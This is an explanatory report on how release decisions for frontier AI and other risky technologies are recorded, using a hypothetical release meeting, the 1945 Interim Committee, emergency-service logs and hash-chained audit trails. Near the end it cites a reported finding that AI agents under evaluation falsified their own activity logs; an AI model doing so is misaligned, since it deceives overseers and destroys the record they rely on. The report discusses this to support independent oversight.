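# Decision records for high-stakes technology releases: minutes, written reasons and audit trails

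## What is a decision record, and what is it supposed to do?

A decision record is any document, made as part of deciding, that shows who decided what, on what evidence and why. Examples include the written rulings judges sign, the minutes company secretaries take at board meetings, and the checklists pilots sign before take-off. Risk management standards usually call for similar records. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists recording and reporting among the activities that run across every stage of risk management, but leaves them out of its survey to keep the scope manageable.

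This report covers decisions by a small group to release a powerful technology that it may not be able to take back. The main case is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A record of such a decision could serve the people who took part or someone who wants an explanation years later, and these readers need different documents.

### One meeting, five records

Suppose four people at an AI company meet for fifty minutes to decide whether to release a system that writes software. Reyes, who runs testing, reports that her team got working attack code out of it in 3 of 40 attempts. Engineers have since built a filter that blocks those three attacks, and she wants two more weeks to try others. Lind, who runs sales, mentions that a competitor launches on Monday. Marsh, the chief executive, asks Reyes how worried she is. Reyes says she doesn't know, but she wouldn't ship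 it yet. The company's lawyer says nothing. Marsh says "let's go Friday, with the filter", and they move on to the next item.

A transcript is a word-for-word record of what people said. It would include Reyes's hesitation, Lind's remark about the competitor and the order in which they spoke. But it would contain few reasons, because Marsh never gave one. If Marsh and Lind had settled the matter by phone the night before, the transcript would not show it.

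Minutes are an edited summary of a meeting, and the people who attended usually approve them. The company secretary might write that the committee reviewed the test results, noted some concerns about security and agreed to release on Friday with additional filtering. All of that is true, but because it refers only to "the committee", readers can't tell that Reyes objected and Marsh made the decision. It also omits the request for two weeks.

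A reasoned record is a written statement of the grounds for a decision, including the answer to objections. To produce one, Marsh would have to supply what she left out at the meeting. She might write that the filter blocks every attack the testers found and that two more weeks would probably turn up little. Reyes could then check that claim and dispute it. But the competitor's launch would not appear in the record unless Marsh chose to mention it. A reasoned record contains the reasons someone was willing to sign, which may not be the reasons that led to the decision.

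A decision log is a running, dated list of decisions, each with its reasons and its owner. The entry for Friday's release takes up a line or two and leaves out most of the argument. But a reader who scrolls up might find that Marsh has turned down Reyes's last three requests for more time, a pattern that the record of a single meeting would not show.

An audit trail is a time-ordered set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct what people did and on whose authority. Here it would consist of the test report, the version of the system it covered, Marsh's approval at 16:52 and the engineer's change that switched the filter on. It need not contain reasons, but it may contain a fact that nobody in the room knew, such as that the version released on Friday was newer than the one Reyes's team had tested.

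An investigator would probably want the audit trail first and the transcript second, but the reasoned record is more useful to a colleague who hopes to change Marsh's mind before Friday.

### Why responsibility blurs

A real release decision takes longer than fifty minutes and involves more people. In outline, staff run tests and write up the evidence, an advisory group reads it and makes a recommendation, an executive decides, and a board may reverse that decision. The names of these bodies differ between AI developers. The deciding group consists of the few people who must agree to the release and those who formally advise them.

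If the release goes badly, everyone in this chain can truthfully say that someone else made the decision. The testers reported a number and left others to judge whether it was acceptable. The advisers judged it from a two-page summary. The executive followed expert advice, and the board could have intervened but heard no reason to. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. The evidence also loses detail at each step up, so Reyes's "I honestly don't know" may reach the board as "3 of 40, mitigated".

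*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. A record of the final meeting alone would miss the earlier ones, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. The paper proposes that an identifiable person, rather than a committee or a job title, should own every consequential decision, and that the record should keep the evidence and challenges alongside that person's name. This is meant to stop committees from obscuring who made a decision, without making one person answer for the failure of a whole institution. These aims conflict more than the paper suggests, because the person named in the record is the easiest one for a later inquiry to blame.

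### Four ways a record could change a decision

The simplest hope for a decision record is that writing it makes the writer think harder. While drafting her paragraph, Marsh may find that she can't explain why two weeks of testing isn't worth having. This can work even if nobody reads the record, but she has to write it while she can still change her mind. If she writes it the following Monday, she will be defending a decision already made.

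A written reason also gives colleagues something to challenge. Once Marsh writes that the filter blocks every known attack, Reyes can reply that her request was about unknown attacks. For that to happen, Marsh has to circulate the draft before Friday and Reyes has to feel free to answer it.

A decision record can also help the group learn. A year later, members can compare what they expected with what happened, if they wrote down expectations specific enough to be proved wrong and somebody goes back to read them.

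Finally, a board, a court or a regulator can later call Marsh to account. This can improve Friday's decision only if she expects to be questioned and decides differently as a result. So the record has to survive, somebody with authority has to be able to get it, and Marsh has to believe that they will read it.

These four claims are separate, and evidence for one does little to support the others. Experiments on accountability, for instance, mainly test whether the writer thinks harder, and they don't show whether companies reread their old decisions. The mechanisms can also work against each other. A record that stays in a safe might sharpen Marsh's thinking, but it could never expose her to a regulator. If she expects a hostile lawyer to read it, she might be more careful, but Reyes might keep quiet.

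Rosenbacke and colleagues mostly emphasize the record's role in challenge and later review. They propose that the record be made before anyone acts on the decision, and that it show who objected, what they said and whether the decider accepted, overrode or ignored them. If staff log an objection afterwards, they warn, the record shows only that somebody heard it, not whether it could have changed anything. They draw on practice in other professions and on governance theory, but concede that none of the theory establishes that their measures would work.

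### What it means to be accountable

Answerability is the duty to explain a decision, whether or not any consequence follows. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a record by itself can supply only answerability. Full accountability, in their view, also requires that the explanation can lead to a correction, a change in the institution or a sanction.

Others can judge Marsh on how the release turned out (outcome accountability) or on how she reached the decision (process accountability). Outcomes are easier to see, but they depend a lot on luck, since a reckless release may do no harm and a careful one may do a great deal. People who expect to be judged on outcomes also learn to avoid hard cases, like the surgeon in the paper who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sick. When disasters are rare, a group could also release carelessly for years before there was any outcome to judge it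 by.

For these reasons, the paper proposes that reviewers ask whether the deciders disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and refrained from retaliating against the critic. This is process accountability, which has its own weakness because a group can learn to produce the right documents without changing how it decides. The paper acknowledges this danger in general terms, citing research on organisations that adopt procedures to gain legitimacy and then bypass them.

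Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known, complicates both kinds of judgement. A reviewer will read Reyes's "I wouldn't ship it yet" as a plain warning if criminals use the attack code, but as a tester's ordinary caution if nothing happens. A record from before the release helps because it preserves what people knew and how sure they were. It doesn't remove the bias, because the reviewer still knows the outcome and therefore which of forty worries in the file to look for.

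### The Interim Committee's notes, 1945

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, set up a temporary committee to advise him on atomic energy, with President Truman's approval. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes its official function, which began with wartime controls and "later publicity". The members included the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, the Navy under secretary Ralph Bard and the future Secretary of State James Byrnes. Four physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised it as a Scientific Panel. The notes were top secret, so no outside reader could hold the members accountable, and the case can't show whether records restrain anyone. But the papers are now open, and the setting resembles a release decision, in that a few people and their advisers were considering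 the first use of a new technology under time pressure.

R. Gordon Arneson, an army lieutenant in his late twenties who had been a unit historian in Cairo, took the notes. In *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (1990), recorded for the Truman Library in 1989, he said he knew the meetings were historic and "had better make damn sure that I was reporting them correctly". He kept about fifty pages of minutes and a separate daily log. The Truman Library's online catalogue, *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb*, lists notes of eight meetings from 9 May to 19 July and a log that continues to 16 November. It dates the notes of the first meeting to 17 May, eight days after it took place.

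The *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945) for 19 July show Arneson's method most clearly. The committee was going through a draft bill for a peacetime atomic energy commission, and Arneson recorded by name who held each view on whether military officers should sit on it. Bush and Conant wanted civilians only. General Royall wanted strong military representation, partly because he thought Congress would then act faster. George Harrison, in the chair, and General Groves, who ran the bomb project, each suggested a middle course. Arneson gave most of the reasons but no result, and two lieutenants went off to redraft the bill. Elsewhere he wrote "it was agreed" without names, so a reader can't tell who argued for a point and who merely didn't object.

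The same notes contain one short item on the bomb itself. Three days after the first test explosion and eighteen days before the bombing of Hiroshima, Harrison read out the cables he and Stimson had exchanged about the result, "as a matter of information", and the committee agreed unanimously that Oppenheimer should get a letter of congratulations. Arneson recorded nothing there about whether or how to use the weapon.

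The committee had dealt with that question at the end of May. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents, summarises Arneson's notes for 31 May. The members wanted the greatest psychological effect and agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". In a 1947 magazine article, *The Decision To Use The Atomic Bomb*, Stimson wrote that the committee "carefully considered" a detailed advance warning or a demonstration in an uninhabited area, and discarded both as impractical.

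According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, the 31 May discussion of a demonstration took place over lunch. The heading of Arneson's minutes lists two sessions, from 10:00 to 1:15 and from 2:15 to 4:15, so lunch fell in the hour between them. Burr's summary of the minutes covers secrecy, the Soviet Union, the effect on Japan and "undesirable scientists", but not a demonstration. Arneson may have recorded the subject and the summary left it out. Still, a discussion over lunch is easily left out of minutes, and this one concerned the main alternative to bombing a city.

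The idea was considered again. The Scientific Panel wrote its advice on 16 June, and the committee reaffirmed its position on 21 June, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. The panel's paper, which the museum reproduces as *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), is the closest document in the file to a reasoned record. It opens with the physicists' two aims, saving American lives in the war and good international relations afterwards, and recommends telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it.

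Other doubts are recorded in other files. On 29 May General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, warned of the "opprobrium" that might follow from ill-considered use, and an assistant secretary recorded the warning in a private memorandum that Burr reprints. Bard joined the unanimous recommendation of 1 June but dissented later, so the minutes of that meeting could not include his dissent. Leo Szilard and other scientists petitioned Truman on 17 July. A reader needs all of these records to judge how much disagreement there was. CMH's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb*, the US Army's history, adds that participants' later accounts revealed further facts.

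Later accounts can also be unreliable. Arneson recalled in 1989 that Stimson did not ask the committee's opinion about using the bomb, because he regarded that as a matter for himself and Marshall to take to the president. Yet Arneson's memorandum of 6 June 1945, also in Burr's collection, lists target criteria and an attack "without prior warning" among the committee's actions. Perhaps the members gave advice that Stimson had not formally requested. The memorandum is better evidence of what the committee did, because Arneson wrote it that week and gave his recollection forty-four years later.

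The largest gap in the record is at the presidential level. Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, finds it unclear when Truman decided to use the bomb. The closest thing to a presidential directive is an order of 25 July, which Stimson approved, from the acting army chief of staff to the commander of the strategic air forces. A handwritten note by Truman from the end of that month reads "release when ready", but Arneson and Johnson concluded in 1989 that he meant a press statement. This gap led to a dispute over whether there was a decision at all. Of the historians Burr cites, Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that Truman made "a real decision" between diplomacy and warfare, while Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the bomb would be used. Robert Norris calls it "a decision not to override previous plans". An AI developer could end up with the same gap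 if it kept thorough minutes of its safety committee but the chief executive approved the release in an unrecorded phone call.

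## How is a decision record written and kept?

Emergency services, drug companies and software teams all have standard forms for recording decisions, with many of the same fields. JESIP's *Joint Decision Log* (2016) is a template from the programme that helps UK police, fire and ambulance crews work together. It has boxes for what the commanders know, the risks, the relevant policies, the options, the decision and its rationale, and a later review. It also has separate lines for the names of the people who made the decision and the person who wrote it down. A record of a release decision needs those fields and a few more, because the people making the decision have time to argue and may want to learn from the result.

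Suppose Marsh's company completes such a form on the Thursday before its release. The finished entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry 31 |
|---|---|
| Opened and closed | Thursday 5 November 2026, 10:15 to 16:52. Planned release: Friday, 17:00. |
| Question | Do we release version 2.4 of the coding system to the public on Friday? |
| Options | A: release to everyone on Friday, with the filter. B: wait two weeks while Reyes's team tests. C: release on Friday to our 400 existing business customers, and to everyone else after two weeks of testing. |
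| Evidence | On version 2.3, without the filter, testers got working attack code in 3 of 40 attempts. The filter blocks all three attacks. A competitor launches on Monday, and Lind expects us to lose one large customer if we wait. |
| Gaps | Nobody has tested version 2.4. Nobody has tried to get round the filter. |
| Forecasts | Two more weeks of testing will turn up a new working attack: Reyes 60%, Marsh 20%. Someone outside the company will show a way round the filter by 6 December: Reyes 30%, Marsh 10%. |
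| Objection | Reyes: "The filter stops the attacks we know about. I wanted two weeks to look for the others." |
| Answer | Marsh: I accept this for the public release and overrule it for the 400. We know who they are and can cut off any account within the hour. |
| Decision and owner | Option C. Marsh decided. Reyes and Lind advised. Dunne, our lawyer, read the entry and had no objection. Ward, the company secretary, wrote it up. |
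| Can we undo it? | We can withdraw the system. We can't take back code that customers have already copied. |
| Reopen if | Testers get attack code from version 2.4 in more than 3 of 40 attempts, or anyone gets round the filter. Reyes can switch off access without asking. |
| Outcome, added 7 December | Testers found two new attacks by 18 November, and engineers extended the filter to block them. Public release on 24 November. Nobody outside has shown a way round the filter. |

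At the meeting, the choice was between Friday, which Marsh wanted, and the two weeks Reyes wanted. Option C came up only because Ward asked whether there was a third possibility to put on the form. Later readers also need to see the options, because they can't judge a choice without knowing the alternatives. Humberside Fire and Rescue Service's *Decision Log Policy* lists "other options considered" among the things a log should show.

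Ward had to look up the version number to complete the evidence field, so the group learned before the release that the tests covered only version 2.3. The field also includes the competitor's launch because it affected the decision, even though it has nothing to do with safety.

Listing the gaps protects the people who make the decision. *Quality Decision-Making Practices in Pharmaceutical Companies and Regulatory Authorities* (Bujar, McAuslane and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of drug companies and medicines regulators about their records. One respondent thought a group should write down the known factors outside its control, because otherwise its decision could later be "falsely suspected for failure".

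Marsh's answer appears directly below Reyes's objection so that a reader can check whether it addresses the objection. Dunne said nothing at the meeting, but he had to state in the record whether he objected. The record includes conditions for reopening the decision because people tend to change the standard once they see the results. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to medical trials, where researchers register in advance what will count as a pass.

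Marsh can still complete every field and release to everyone on Friday, but a colleague who reads the entry on Thursday has a day to persuade her not to.

### Why the time of writing matters

An entry made after a release can explain or defend it but can't change it. If Ward had opened the entry on the following Monday, option C would have been gone, because the public would already have had the system. The wrong version number would have been an embarrassment rather than a reason to run more tests. Marsh's forecasts would have been worthless, because she would already have known whether the weekend was quiet.

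Emergency services have a different reason to write promptly, which is that their notes may become evidence. *Decision Logs* (Langer, 2025), a presentation for pipeline operators, gives the general rule for such notes, which is to make them at the time or as soon as possible afterwards. JESIP's *Joint Decision Logging* (2022) asks for a short explanation of any delay longer than a few minutes. It also tells staff to strike through mistakes with a single line, never erase them, and rule off blank space so that nobody can add anything later.

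These rules guard against poor memory and later invention. They allow a commander to act before writing, since writing first would often be impossible at a fire. A group with several days to decide can follow a stricter rule and release nothing until the entry is closed.

Software can help to enforce the requirement that a release be approved first. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) suggests that a log's format could require an approval entry before any entry for a completed deployment. This would expose a release without an approval, but the log would still accept an approval with an inadequate reason, such as "fine".

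### Scoring the forecasts

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a way to score probability forecasts in 1950. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the Brier score is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

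Two of the forecasts in entry 31 came due by 7 December. Testers found new attacks, so Reyes scores 0.16 for her 60% forecast and Marsh scores 0.64 for her 20% forecast. Nobody outside got round the filter, so Reyes scores 0.09 and Marsh scores 0.01. Reyes averages 0.125 and Marsh averages 0.325, but each did better on one question, and two forecasts are far too few to show who has better judgement.

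The scores become informative only over many forecasts. Suppose a group forecasts 20 events at 10% each and two of them happen. Its average score is (2 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01) / 20 = 0.09. Forecasts of 30% would have scored 0.13, and forecasts of 1% about 0.098. Over the long run, people get the best score by giving the probability they actually believe, but luck can easily hide a difference as small as the one between 0.09 and 0.098. Even when 10% is exactly right, ten independent events will all fail to happen about 35% of the time.

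This makes the Brier score a poor test of forecasts about catastrophes. A company that puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% for each release could be wrong by a factor of ten and see no evidence of it for decades. It can learn more by forecasting events that happen often and resolve soon, such as whether another two weeks of testing will find anything. Doing well on those is only a weak reason to trust its forecasts of rarer events.

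Some forecasts about a release can be checked only if the group chooses the option they concern. If Marsh had waited, nobody would have learned whether outsiders could get round the filter in November. A cautious group therefore gets less feedback on the risks it avoids.

### Loggists, software teams and NASA

In UK emergency services, a loggist often keeps the log while the commander runs the response. *Take 5*, a staff bulletin from the East of England Ambulance Service, describes the loggist's job as capturing when and why commanders made certain decisions, and what they did next. One of Langer's sample entries records a decision to set an inner cordon at 200 metres and gives three reasons: the defined safety distance, the need for a safe working area, and control over access and protective equipment.

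The log can matter years later. At a hearing of the Nottingham Inquiry (2026), counsel asked a witness about entry 91 of a decision log, which concerned press questions about an earlier assault on an emergency worker and a warrant that nobody had executed. The entries were numbered, so everyone at the hearing could find the same passage.

London Fire Brigade's *Improving the Recording of Decisions* (2021) reports that nobody started a decision log at the Grenfell Tower fire for a considerable time, and that the officer who then became loggist had no formal training. The brigade responded with a tiered system. Routine incidents need only the usual radio messages. A single important decision, such as a departure from standard procedure to attempt a rescue, is recorded on a short form. A trained loggist keeps a full log at major incidents and at others likely to attract scrutiny. The brigade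 expected fewer than ten of these a year. Six pilot courses, enough to train 76 people, cost £7,200, while training every operational officer would have cost about £500,000.

An AI developer could use these tiers too. It could write a full entry for each release and for any departure from its safety framework, meaning its published rules on which risks it tests for and what must hold before release. Smaller decisions would need only a line or two. The developer could also use a loggist, such as a company secretary, who doesn't care whether the system ships on Friday and so may write a fairer entry than Marsh would. Gloucestershire County Council's *Incident Management Log Book* states that the decision-maker remains responsible for the log's contents even when a loggist writes it.

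Software teams tend to keep shorter records, with no separate writer. In *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), the programmer Michael Nygard proposed writing a page or two for each important design choice, with a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the bad ones. The team numbers these architecture decision records and stores them beside the code. When a decision changes, the team writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded, so newcomers can see what the team used to think. The format suits choices that a team can soon revise. It has no standard field for objections or forecasts, which matter more when a release is hard to undo.

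NASA's practice is the most useful model for handling objections. Under its project management rules, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissenting opinion. After a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their differing positions and their recommendations, and send it to a manager at the next level. That manager's decision goes to the dissenter and into the project record. The dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency.

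When two sides write one document together, each must put its case in terms that the other accepts as accurate. Reyes and Marsh would have to agree, for example, that nobody had tested version 2.4. A company with four people in the room has fewer levels to appeal to, so the appeal might go to a board member.

Decision-makers can overrule a dissent that is on the record. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, advised against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. The two men explained their position in a public statement but did not appeal, because they thought the crew could return safely even if foam damaged the shuttle. The statement shows that the disagreement was about the risk to the shuttle rather than to the crew. Discovery flew without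 serious damage that July, though this doesn't settle who was right.

### Do people keep these records and use them?

Drug companies are the closest comparison in the research, because they also decide whether to seek the release of a product that may hurt people. Bujar and colleagues received answers in 2019 from 12 large companies and 11 regulators. All the companies and ten of the regulators had a system for recording major decisions. Eleven companies recorded the decision and eight recorded the evidence, but only four recorded how they reached the decision. Among the regulators, nine recorded the decision, nine recorded the evidence and six recorded how they reached the decision.

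Forecasts were among the items most often missing from the records. About 58% of the companies and 50% of the regulators wrote down the predicted outcome of a decision. Without that prediction, nobody can compare the expected result with the actual one. Keeping records was compulsory, but most organisations offered no incentive to use them and had no feedback mechanism to check whether anyone did. Staff blamed poor search tools, paperwork and turnover, and participants at a related workshop mentioned legal liability.

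The survey was small, the organisations described their own habits, and the companies belonged to the research centre that ran the survey and had designed the form it was promoting. But the organisations had reason to make their habits sound better than they were, so the weak results for forecasts and process are probably not too harsh.

Records of decisions made under time pressure often preserve the decision but not the reasons for it. Whitnall (2021), in *Capturing Real Time Decisions and Their Supporting Rationale in High-Risk Policing Environments*, interviewed nine police commanders in Queensland, each with more than 20 years' experience. They relied on recorded police radio in the early stages of an incident and wrote notes later, often when it was over. One explained that someone listening to the recording would hear the final decision but not the options. Another disliked looking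 down at a notebook during an incident and usually got someone else to write. Whitnall, an officer in the same force, found no organisational structure for recording decisions and thought the surviving information was unlikely to withstand scrutiny.

Hospital teams had similar gaps in their records, even without the time pressure of a siege. In *Multidisciplinary cancer care in Spain, or when the function creates the organ*, half the clinicians interviewed recorded team decisions in the patient's electronic record. The teams lacked common forms and administrative support, and often nobody had clear responsibility for the minutes. Missing records can also bias later research. *Performance indicators for initial regional medical response to major incidents* could include only incidents with enough documentation, and it warned that this might have biased its sample.

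An AI developer probably has search tools and usually has more time than a police commander, but the drug companies had time too. Their results suggest that a developer should assign someone to revisit old entries, because otherwise the outcome field will probably stay empty. None of these studies measured whether better records led to better decisions.

### A five-stage record with a named owner

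Under the October 2026 proposal from Rosenbacke and colleagues, outsiders could check this sort of internal record. Each record would cover five stages, all of which Entry 31 would satisfy: the sources of the evidence, any challenge made before the decision, who made the decision, whether the company could still halt or reverse it, and the result, added later.

An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary showing that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The company could withhold other details only if it stated why and for how long. The summary would name an executive who overrode a warning, but the critic's name would stay with the supervisor so that junior staff could object without being punished for it. This protection would be weak at a small company, where a summary of entry 31 that mentioned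 a challenge from the testing team would be enough to identify Reyes.

The paper also wants companies to publish how many decisions they recorded, and how many of those were challenged, changed after a challenge, or stopped. It argues that the number changed after a challenge is the most informative. Marsh's move from option A to option C would add to that number, which would suggest that objections at her company have some effect. But the number would be easy to inflate, because a manager could start with a reckless proposal and then switch to the one she wanted all along. The paper expects people to game its separate measures of building and checking time, and the same concern applies here.

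The number of records is also a problem, because the paper calls for records of the many earlier decisions behind a release as well as the release itself. Participants in the drug industry workshop were similarly concerned about small decisions that later cause large problems. A log with one line for each minor decision and a full entry for each major one might be manageable, but someone would still have to judge which decisions are major.

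A developer could start keeping and publishing such records without waiting for a law or a supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues claim that signing for decisions does not slow any of the professions that already do it, but they offer no measurements. They disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### How to make a log tamper-evident

A record is of little use to an outsider if the company can secretly rewrite it. A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes. It usually relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change gives a different one.

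In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) joined to entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the fingerprint of entry i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. To add an entry, the software attaches the new text to the previous fingerprint and runs the function on the result. Each fingerprint therefore depends on its own entry and every earlier one.

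In a toy version, the starting value is 1. Each new fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the number in the entry and dividing by 997. The first fingerprint is 7 × 1 + 3 = 10, and the next is 7 × 10 + 14 = 84. Suppose someone later changes entry 2 so that Reyes appears to have asked for 2 more days instead of 14.

| Entry | Number in the original | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
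|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Successful attacks in testing | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 2. Extra days Reyes requested | 14 (changed to 2) | 84 | 72 |
| 3. Time of Marsh's approval | 1652 | 246 | 162 |
| 4. Time the engineer turned on the filter | 1710 | 441 | 850 |

If the forger changes only the text, anyone who repeats the calculation will get 72 for entry 2 instead of the 84 recorded in the log. A forger who controls the whole log can also replace the last three fingerprints with 72, 162 and 850. The chain is then consistent, so a check that uses only the log will pass. To catch this, someone outside the company must already hold the original final fingerprint, 441, and compare it with 850.

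Likewise, if the forger removes entry 4 from the end, the remaining three entries form a valid chain, and only the person holding 441 can tell that something is missing. An auditor can't rule out such changes by replaying a bare chain that its owner can rebuild, so Ojewale and colleagues claim too much when they write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the log. Elsewhere they suggest depositing evidence with an outside timestamping service and having each writer sign entries cryptographically, either of which would make such a rewrite harder. An outside deposit protects only the entries made before it, so a company that deposits a fingerprint once a year could rewrite most of a year.

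Real systems need a much stronger function than the toy one. After the change to entry 2, a forger could get 441 back by changing the time in entry 4 to 1301. The open-source tool that Ojewale and colleagues built uses SHA-256, a standard hash function for which nobody knows a practical way to make such a compensating change. A short fingerprint also reveals very little about the entries, so the outsider can hold it without access to company secrets.

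One paper describes a tool that puts human decisions in the same log as technical events such as training runs and deployments. An approval entry includes its owner, the rationale, the systems it covers and any conditions. The log has similar entries for waivers of normal controls and for formal statements, such as a statement that an evaluation is complete. An investigator can then see whether a deployment came before or after its approval without searching through emails. The paper demonstrates that the software works, but leaves for future research whether auditors use such logs and whether keeping them changes how developers behave.

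The chain can't show that an entry is true or that every decision was logged. If Marsh mistakenly writes that the filter blocks every attack, the chain will preserve that entry just as it preserves accurate ones. Automatic entries for deployments help a little with missing decisions, because a release with no matching approval stands out. But if Marsh and Lind agreed by phone to skip a test, the log would show no sign of it.

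### Who keeps the record, and who can read it

How long a record should last depends on what it is for. London Fire Brigade planned to delete body-camera footage after 28 days unless someone needed it for learning or an investigation. The footage contains personal data, and the brigade also expected unions to worry about its use in disciplinary cases. Gloucestershire County Council keeps its written incident logs for a very long time. A developer could similarly delete a meeting's recording fairly soon and keep the approved entry for years. Harm from a release may take a long time to surface, so the entry should outlast the system it describes and probably the jobs of the people who wrote it. AI laws also set some retention periods.

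Access usually comes in tiers. Gloucestershire's log is not allowed to leave the incident coordination centre. Ojewale and colleagues propose keeping fingerprints and redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to fuller records under stricter control. They also propose logging who inspects the evidence and when. For entry 31, the four people at the meeting and Ward might see everything, the board might see all but the attack details, and customers might see only the decision and its conditions. Some secrecy is reasonable even at a company that has done nothing wrong, because a public description of a weakness in the filter could help someone exploit it.

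Legal privilege complicates record-keeping because a company can usually refuse to hand over confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice. But in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that privilege protects the communication and not the underlying facts. Dunne's presence in the room therefore doesn't make the result of 3 in 40 privileged. Ward can reduce later arguments by putting Dunne's advice in a separate note and recording the note's existence, but not its contents, in entry 31. Mixing legal advice with facts in the entry could lead to a dispute over all of it, and an investigator may receive it with half the lines blacked out.

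### AI tools as minute-takers

Software that listens to a meeting and drafts the minutes is appealing because people often fail to write anything down. London Fire Brigade was looking for a dictation app in 2021, partly because some officers with dyslexia found it hard to write a log under pressure. Cameras are another option. According to The Manc's *Firefighters to now wear cameras after Manchester Arena Inquiry recommendations*, Greater Manchester's fire service is introducing 233 cameras, partly to record decision-making.

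Transcription tools sometimes add words that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper on recorded speech, including recordings of people with a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, which were more common when speakers paused for longer. The tests date from 2023, and newer tools may do better. Even a low error rate matters in a record of who objected to what, particularly because people often pause before they object.

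Errors in summaries can be harder to notice. A fluent summary might turn Reyes's "I wouldn't ship it yet" into "Reyes raised some concerns", which is accurate enough that a tired reader would approve it. So the people at the meeting should check the draft while they still remember the discussion, and Reyes herself should approve the wording of her objection. Gloucestershire's rule about loggists works here too, so Marsh would remain responsible for the entry whoever or whatever drafted it.

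When a decision concerns an AI system, who writes the record also needs care. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a UN panel's finding that AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI falsified their own activity logs in 2026. They propose that the system monitoring an agent, and never the agent itself, should record what the agent did. By the same logic, Ward shouldn't ask version 2.4 to draft entry 31.

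## Does having to write down reasons make a person decide better?

Writing down reasons can make a person decide better, but much depends on when they write, who they expect to read it and whether they already want a particular answer. Unlike surveys of how organisations keep records, experiments can compare decisions made with and without written reasons. In most of these experiments, though, one person spends a few minutes on a made-up case, so the results apply better to Marsh writing her answer to Reyes than to the meeting before it.

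### When accountability reduces bias

In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability, in which people typically expect to justify a judgement to somebody. They concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical only under fairly narrow conditions. Before deciding, people must learn that they will be accountable. They must also not know what their audience thinks, and the audience must judge their process rather than the outcome.

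Without these conditions, a person can satisfy an audience in easier ways than by thinking harder. If Marsh knows that the board wants to launch on Friday, she can simply agree. If she doesn't know what the board wants, she has to prepare for objections from both sides, and she may find one she can't answer. If she learns only after announcing the launch that she must explain it, she will probably look for arguments in its favour.

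Thinking harder doesn't always help, either. *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?* (Chen and Libgober, 2023) quotes the review's warning that accountability won't reduce bias if the extra attention brings "no new ways of solving the problem" to mind. Marsh could study Reyes's test results all evening and still not realise that they came from an older version of the system. Accountability can also make a bias worse when one option is easier to justify than the other.

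Tetlock and Mellers (2011) later summarised the mixed results for US intelligence agencies in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Accountable people sometimes gave better-calibrated probabilities (the events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time) and took evidence against their own view more seriously. But in other experiments they grew defensive, stuck with failing investments and let uninformative details distract them.

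Some experiments also found that people avoided risk and ambiguity more when they were held accountable. It is hard to judge whether this improves release decisions, because a more cautious group will release fewer dangerous systems even if it is no better at telling which systems are dangerous.

### Judging the process or the outcome

Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared process and outcome accountability in 1996 by asking people to judge the attitudes of others. Participants in the process group expected an interview about how they had reached their answers, while those in the outcome group could earn a bonus for good answers. The process group gave better-calibrated probabilities. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought outcome accountability gave people an incentive but no guidance, and compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

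Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, list several similar results but doubt that they apply to real organisations. An interview may have made participants feel that the researchers respected their views, which a bonus wouldn't have done. Participants who answered for their process also usually didn't know what the researchers regarded as a good process, so they had to think broadly. Employees often know what the approved process looks like and can copy it, as Marsh could if she had already filled in thirty entries.

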